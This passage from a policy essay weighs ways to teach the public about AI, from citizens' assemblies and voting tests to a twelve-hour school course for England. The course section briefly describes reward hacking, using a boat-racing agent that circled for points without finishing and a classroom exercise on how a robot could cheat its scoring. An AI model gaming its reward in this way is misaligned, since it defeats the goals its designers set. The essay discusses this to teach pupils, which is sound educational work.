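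A leaflet also reaches people who aren't curious about the subject, but it works best when readers can act on it. The AIDS leaflet explained how to avoid infection, and one on cloned voices could advise families to hang up and ring back. A leaflet on losing control of AI would have no comparable advice and could frighten people without helping them much. It would be more useful before a vote on a particular law, when it could explain what the law would change.

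Governments are also tempted to campaign. In 2016 the British government spent about £9.3 million on a leaflet that urged every household to vote to stay in the European Union. Ireland's Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that the government may not spend public money on one side of a referendum, and parliament then set up an independent commission to inform voters. At first the commission had to publish arguments for and against each proposal, but parliament removed that task in 2001 and left it to explain what people were voting on. An independent body could explain an AI law to the public in the same way. Setting out the arguments would be harder, as the Irish change suggests, because the body would have to decide which ones to include.

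### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly teaches a small group in depth rather than giving everyone brief instruction. Organisers choose members partly by lot so that they resemble the population, and members hear from experts before debating and making recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected residents met over three weekends and presented their views on how the EU should handle AI.

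In two smaller British juries, people without technical training used such teaching to distinguish between uses of AI that a general rule would treat alike. In 2019, 36 people in Coventry and Manchester spent five days considering whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. They mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but cared more about explanations for hiring and criminal justice.

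Taking part in a citizens' assembly is voluntary, which makes it easy to defend. But most people decline the invitation, and those who accept may be unusually interested in politics. Organisers can correct for age, sex and education when they make the final selection, but correcting for interest is harder. A state could make service compulsory, as it does for juries. It would then have to explain why people should give up three weekends for a body that only advises, when a jury's verdict is binding.

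The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Assembly members may change their minds because of what they hear, but everyone else hasn't heard it and has no particular reason to accept their conclusions. The Belgian panel taught about one adult in 150,000. If a government simply adopted such a panel's recommendations, nearly all adults would be deferring to people they did not choose.

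In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of about two dozen voters studies a ballot proposal for several days and writes a one-page statement, which the state has printed in the pamphlet it sends to voters. The political scientist John Gastil and colleagues found that reading these statements improved voters' knowledge of the proposals. A similar page on a proposed AI law would reach people just before they decided, when teaching is most likely to be useful.

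### Making the vote conditional on instruction

None of these measures ensures that voters know anything about AI. A government could ensure that only by requiring people to take a course or pass a test before they vote. Jason Brennan, an American political philosopher, defends voting restrictions of this general kind in *Against Democracy* (2016), though not for AI in particular. He calls rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy".

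Brennan's argument starts from a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. Most people would think it unjust to punish the defendant on that verdict, even if he were guilty. Brennan infers that people have a right not to be subject to important decisions that others make incompetently. Elections can also deprive people of their liberty, money or lives, so he thinks citizens are entitled to object to being governed by voters who know almost nothing. One remedy he considers is a licence to vote, which anyone could earn by passing a test of basic political knowledge.

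The Mexican philosopher Claudio López-Guerra has proposed something closer to required instruction. Under his "enfranchisement lottery", the state would draw a random sample of citizens before each election. Only they could vote, and they would first go through a period of learning and discussion. The group would work much like a citizens' assembly with the power to choose the government.

Brennan is right that careless voters can harm others, and Mill's comparison of voters with jurors supports him. But requiring a driving licence protects other people by keeping bad drivers off the road, and a person without a licence can still take the bus. A person without a vote still has to obey the government that other people elect, and she has lost her own means of resisting policies that harm her.

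David Estlund, another American philosopher, argues that knowledge does not by itself give anyone authority over others. Geoffrey Hinton may understand AI far better than a bus driver does, but that does not entitle him to decide how much risk she should face. Estlund also worries that those who qualified to vote would share biases that no test could detect. Wealthier and better-educated people would be more likely to pass, and on AI they might care more about cheaper services than about the call-centre jobs that would disappear. Brennan replies that voting does little for poorly informed people if they cannot tell which policies would help them. But politicians who need their votes have a reason to find out what they want, and would lose that reason if those people could not vote.

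Voting tests also have a bad record. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress stopped them in 1965. Brennan answers that past abuse doesn't prove that every test must be unfair. But a test about AI would be especially easy to abuse because so much about advanced AI is in dispute. A government could exclude its opponents by treating its own view of the danger as the correct answer. Passing a test limited to settled facts, such as the date of the Hugging Face breach, would show little about whether someone could judge an AI law.

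Such a rule would also conflict with international standards. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, stated in 1996 that it is unreasonable to make voting depend on literacy or education. Even without a test, a required course would exclude people who could not find the time, such as carers and shift workers. AI is only one of the many subjects at stake in an election, and people concerned about climate change or pensions could demand their own courses.

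Under another of Brennan's proposals, everyone would vote, take a short test of political knowledge and state their age, income and other characteristics. Statisticians would then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had scored well. On AI, the estimate would depend on which facts the statisticians counted as knowledge, so the dispute over the test would remain. If a voter understood the warnings about AI and accepted the risk, her vote could count for less because other well-informed people had chosen differently.

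## How a limited curriculum could look

School is still the only place where a government can teach nearly everyone about AI, because adults can mostly refuse instruction. The twelve-hour course described here is one example of what a government could require schools to teach, though no ministry has proposed it. The course assumes England's new curriculum, which starts in September 2028, and tries to meet the five conditions for compulsory content.

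The course would add nothing to primary school, where the draft curriculum already has pupils check sources and learn how people manipulate digital material. Primary teachers would get a page of advice on answering a child who has seen a frightening headline.

### Twelve hours between 11 and 16

| Age | Subject | Hours | Topic | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | Computing | 4 | How AI systems work and fail | Find errors in a chatbot's answers; look for loopholes in a machine's instructions |
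| 13 to 14 | Computing | 2 | Documented incidents | Reconstruct two incidents from published accounts |
| 14 to 15, summer term | Citizenship | 3 | What experts disagree about, and why | Compare three experts; debate whether to slow AI down |
| 15 to 16, autumn term | Citizenship | 3 | How governments control AI, and how citizens can act | Find out who could have intervened; propose a change to the school's AI rules |

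The first two hours would follow the French workshop that made pupils more careful with a chatbot. Pupils would learn that a language model writes by predicting what is likely to come next, so it can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. They would then practise on requests that leave out information the chatbot needs. A school that does not use AI tools could hand out printed chatbot answers.

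The following year, after a short refresher, pupils would study systems that do what they are rewarded for instead of what their designers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Pupils could write scoring rules for a robot that tidies bedrooms, then swap them and look for ways the robot could cheat, such as pushing everything under the bed.

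At 13 or 14, pupils would investigate two incidents. In the first, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It had chosen whom to investigate partly by using an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The second is the Hugging Face breach, which involved far more advanced AI but did much less damage and hurt nobody. For each incident, pupils would write down what happened, how anyone knows, who could have prevented it and what the published accounts leave unexplained.

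The three hours on expert disagreement would start with pupils privately marking on a line how great they think the danger is. The class then reads short statements by three experts, in their own words: one who fears extinction, one who thinks it unlikely but worth guarding against, and one who finds the fear overblown. In the second hour pupils work out why the experts disagree. Some of the disagreement is about facts nobody knows yet, such as whether AI research will speed itself up. Some is about how to interpret a known event, since one expert sees the July breach as a warning and another as a badly built test. The rest is about how much risk the benefits are worth. The third hour is a debate on slowing AI down. The teacher assigns sides by lot, and afterwards pupils write the best argument against their own opinion. The teacher treats both the chance of extinction and the policy as open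 questions.

The last three hours would return to the July breach and ask which public body, if any, could have inspected the test, fined the company or stopped it. Each year's pupils would look up the answer themselves, because it will change. They would compare the EU's AI Act with whatever rules Britain has by then, and learn how to write to an MP, answer a government consultation or complain to the data protection regulator. They could use these methods for any cause or none, and the school would not send their letters.

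In the final hour, students work on a decision they can influence, the school's own rules on AI. Heidi Sipe, a superintendent in Oregon, did something similar, according to Klein. Her student advisory board wanted AI kept out of writing classes, except for initial brainstorming, but some students spoke well of chatbot tutors.

The computing hours serve pupils' interest in not being misled, and pupils cannot judge what they would miss until they have studied the subject. The citizenship hours also serve other people, because pupils who skipped them would still vote. The benefit of these six hours is less certain, which is a reason to try them in some schools before requiring them everywhere.

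### What the lessons would replace

Pupils in England typically have about 25 hours of lessons a week for 38 weeks a year, which comes to 4,750 hours over the five years from 11 to 16. A twelve-hour course on AI would take about a quarter of one per cent of that time. Campaigners for first aid, financial literacy and road safety could also argue that their subjects need very little time, but twenty subjects with twelve hours each would take 5% of the timetable, more than computing now gets.

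AI lessons would also take time from subjects that already have little. Computing gets 3% of teaching time for pupils aged 11 to 14, or about 85 hours over three years, so six hours on AI would take up 7% of the subject's time. Schools could plausibly make room by cutting one of the projects in which pupils combine several programs to make a poster or a short video. Pupils would then get less practice in design, which some of them enjoy more than programming.

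Many schools teach citizenship and health education in one shared weekly lesson. If that lesson lasts an hour, pupils get at most 76 hours across Years 10 and 11, and the course would take six of them. The hours on governing AI could displace less existing content than they seem to, because a class can learn how Parliament makes laws from a bill about AI as well as from any other bill. The three hours on expert disagreement would displace other content, such as a debate on assisted dying or the voting age. A ministry should say which topic it would drop, and it would have to choose while also adding climate change and financial literacy to the same subject.

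### Who would teach them

Matt Wrack, a teachers' union leader, asked how schools would find time for the new subjects, who would teach them and how the government would fund them, ITPro reported. He called for a costed plan with details of how much money schools will receive and when.

The supply of computing teachers has improved from a low base. The Department for Education's *Initial Teacher Training Census* counted 723 people who began training to teach computing in 2025/26, 46% more than the year before and the most since comparable records began in 2012/13. That was 81% of the target. The year before, the government reached only 37%, according to The Independent's *Government’s potential AI qualification ‘may face teacher shortage challenges’*. But part of the rise from 37% to 81% comes from a lower target, which the government had cut by 33%, according to the teachers' magazine Tes.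 Against the old target, the 723 trainees would have been about 54%. The department also began counting trainees who pay their own fees, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

The next recruitment figures may be worse. On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would cut the bursary for computing trainees from £29,000 to £18,000 in 2027 (Lucas, 2026, *DfE slashes most teacher training bursaries again*). Ten days earlier, Chantler-Hicks (2026) had reported in *ITT applications down 19% amid bursaries uncertainty* that applications for teacher training were down by 19%, and by more in shortage subjects. Some potential applicants were waiting to hear which subjects would carry a bursary, so the fall may partly reverse. Worth (2026), in *What next for teacher hiring now that targets are being met?*, thought recruitment was much healthier than before but warned that the cuts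 would worsen the remaining problems.

Citizenship is in a far weaker position. The census found 28 trainees in the subject, about one for every 125 state secondary schools. The government has given citizenship its first bursary since 2010, but for years to come people who trained in other subjects will teach most of these lessons. History teachers would be a good choice because they are used to comparing sources and rival interpretations, and history recruited 127% of its target in 2025/26.

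Because the course replaces other lessons, it needs no extra staff, but teachers would need preparation. If each of England's roughly 3,500 state secondary schools released two teachers for two days, and a supply teacher cost £250 a day, cover would cost about £3.5 million, excluding training and materials. That is under 2% of the £187 million the government put into TechFirst, its technology training programme for young people and workers.

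Wrack's objection about money is therefore easier to answer than his objection about time. The objection about time holds unless the ministry's document creating the new duty also lists what schools may stop teaching. Otherwise each head teacher has to choose what to cut, and the schools with the fewest staff will probably cover AI in a single assembly.

### Present harms and future ones

Justin Reich, the MIT researcher who thinks today's harms give schools enough to discuss, would object to about a third of this course. He told Klein that schools already have to worry about privacy, deepfakes and pupils letting a chatbot do their thinking. Some pupils in every school will face such harms this year.

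Pupils already meet the warnings in the news, as Bernard and McNall point out. This is the usual reply, but it doesn't justify lessons on its own, because the news also covers topics that nobody proposes teaching, such as celebrity divorces.

A better reply is that some of what Reich calls speculation has already happened. A class studying the July breach can work from published reports of a real attack. Present and future harms also raise the same questions about control, since both the Dutch parents and Hugging Face were harmed by systems that nobody outside the organisations using them had properly checked. A pupil who learns to ask who inspected a system can put the question to a benefits office or an AI company.

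The order should still follow Reich's argument. Pupils would learn about errors, bias and cloned voices first, and about the dispute over extinction only at about 15. If a school had only six hours, it should keep four on how AI works and fails, one on the two incidents and one on the experts' disagreement.

### Which subject, and whether to examine it

Giving AI its own subject would make it visible and put somebody in charge of it. But one 45-minute lesson a week from age 11 to 16 would take more than 140 hours, about twelve times as long as the course described here, and every school would need a specialist. An optional qualification for older pupils is easier to defend. The UK government is exploring one in data science and AI for 16- to 18-year-olds, according to *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *A new qualification in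 data science and AI for students in England?* describes the charity's work on the idea with Lionel Tarassenko, an AI researcher, and Simon Peyton Jones, a computer scientist. Even for this qualification, Myles McGinley of the exam board OCR warned of a shortage of expert teachers and examiners, The Independent reported.

Lessons on how AI works fit well in computing, one of the few subjects in the national curriculum at every stage from age 5 to 16, according to the House of Commons Library's *The school curriculum in England* (2025). Teachers in discussions for the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *What students and teachers in England want from a computing curriculum* wanted pupils to understand training data, bias and the limits of AI systems. They also argued that the subject should do more than prepare pupils for exams. But few schools teach computing to everyone after 14, so the later lessons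 would have to be taught elsewhere. Many computing teachers also have little practice in running a political debate.

Citizenship teachers do have that practice, at least in schools that take the subject seriously, and disputes over policy belong in their lessons. Science has better-supplied departments in biology and chemistry, and its pupils already learn how to test a claim. But pupils expect a science teacher to tell them what scientists have found, so they may take a forecast of extinction for a finding. Philosophy would suit the question of how much risk is acceptable, but England does not require it. The closest compulsory subject is religious education, and parents can withdraw a child from it for reasons unrelated to AI. Splitting the course between computing and citizenship avoids most of these problems, but it requires two departments to cooperate.

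An examination would make schools take the citizenship hours seriously, but it would also add to an exam load that the government is trying to reduce. The Department for Education plans to cut GCSE exams by two and a half to three hours for the average pupil. Becky Francis, who led the curriculum review, said that only Singapore comes near England in the volume of exams at 16. Global Times reported that China plans to include AI literacy in its evaluations of pupils and schools. That approach does not require a national exam, but schools that expect to be judged on twelve indicators may drill their pupils in them.

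Exams in this course would cover only the technical content, and only for pupils who choose the computing GCSE. For the rest, a national sample of pupils could sit a short anonymous paper every few years, which would ask them to find the error in a printed chatbot answer, trace a claim to its source and state the best argument against their own view. Pupils would get no individual marks, so they would not have to adjust their opinions of AI companies to please an examiner. Without those marks, some schools would neglect the citizenship hours, and inspectors would have to catch them.

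### Limits that follow from the reasons for compulsion

If a government requires the course because it improves judgement, and because pupils cannot yet judge what they would miss without it, then it has to accept limits on the course's content. Each limit protects at least one of the five conditions and rules out lessons that somebody might plausibly write.

| Limit | Condition it serves | Content that would fail |
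|---|---|---|
| No required conclusion on policy | Fair content | A worksheet that begins "We must slow AI down because" and leaves pupils to finish the sentence |
| No frightening material for young children | Benefit worth the lesson time | A film for eight-year-olds in which machines wipe out a city |
| Named sources | Fair content | A slide saying that "scientists" put the chance of extinction at 10% |
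| A review date and an expiry date | Unmet need; benefit worth the lesson time | A list from 2028 of things AI cannot do, still in use in 2033 |
| Published materials | Fair content | A company's lesson pack that the school may not show to parents |
| An exemption rule | A reason why offering is not enough | Extinction as a running theme in English, art and science, so that no pupil can avoid it |
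| A stated purpose for each lesson | An important interest | An hour on the history of one AI company's products |

The ban on required conclusions applies in both directions, so a poster competition on how AI will make Britain great would break it as clearly as the worksheet would. Pupils may reach either conclusion themselves, and a teacher may give full marks to an essay she disagrees with.

Frightening students is a drawback of a lesson, just as using class time is, and an eight-year-old gains almost nothing from being frightened. The film would be unsuitable for that age even if every expert in it were real and every quotation accurate.

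Review dates conflict with schools' need for stability. The curriculum review that led to England's reforms called for regular "light-touch" updates. AI in Education, a British group that promotes responsible use of AI in schools, welcomed these on condition that teachers, pupils and independent experts have a say. But United Learning, which runs academies across England, warns in its *Curriculum assessment review response* that when a ministry substantially rewrites the curriculum, schools have to plan every lesson again, and children halfway through a sequence find that it no longer fits together.

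Keeping the examples in yearly guidance rather than in the law would mostly satisfy both, because a teacher could swap one incident for another and keep the lesson plan. The whole requirement would expire in August 2033, when the first pupils to start it at 11 have finished, unless Parliament renewed it. Before that vote, the ministry would publish the results of the sample paper and of a short test of what pupils know when they arrive at secondary school. If eleven-year-olds in 2032 already know why a chatbot invents things, the first lessons are no longer needed, and schools should get the hours back. Some schools will be tempted to wait for the requirement to expire, but that is an acceptable drawback because the government would have to justify the requirement a second time.

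The exemption rule would cover only the three hours on expert disagreement. Parents could ask to withdraw a child from those hours, and schools would excuse a pupil with severe anxiety whatever her parents thought. Most pupils in the summer term of Year 10 are within three terms of their sixteenth birthday, so under England's rule for sex education they could choose to attend even if their parents objected.

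Requiring lesson materials to be public makes the other limits enforceable. A parent who suspects that a lesson pushes one policy can read it, and so can an AI company or a campaigner who thinks it gets the facts wrong. But the requirement would prevent schools from using even an excellent lesson if its author insisted on keeping it private.
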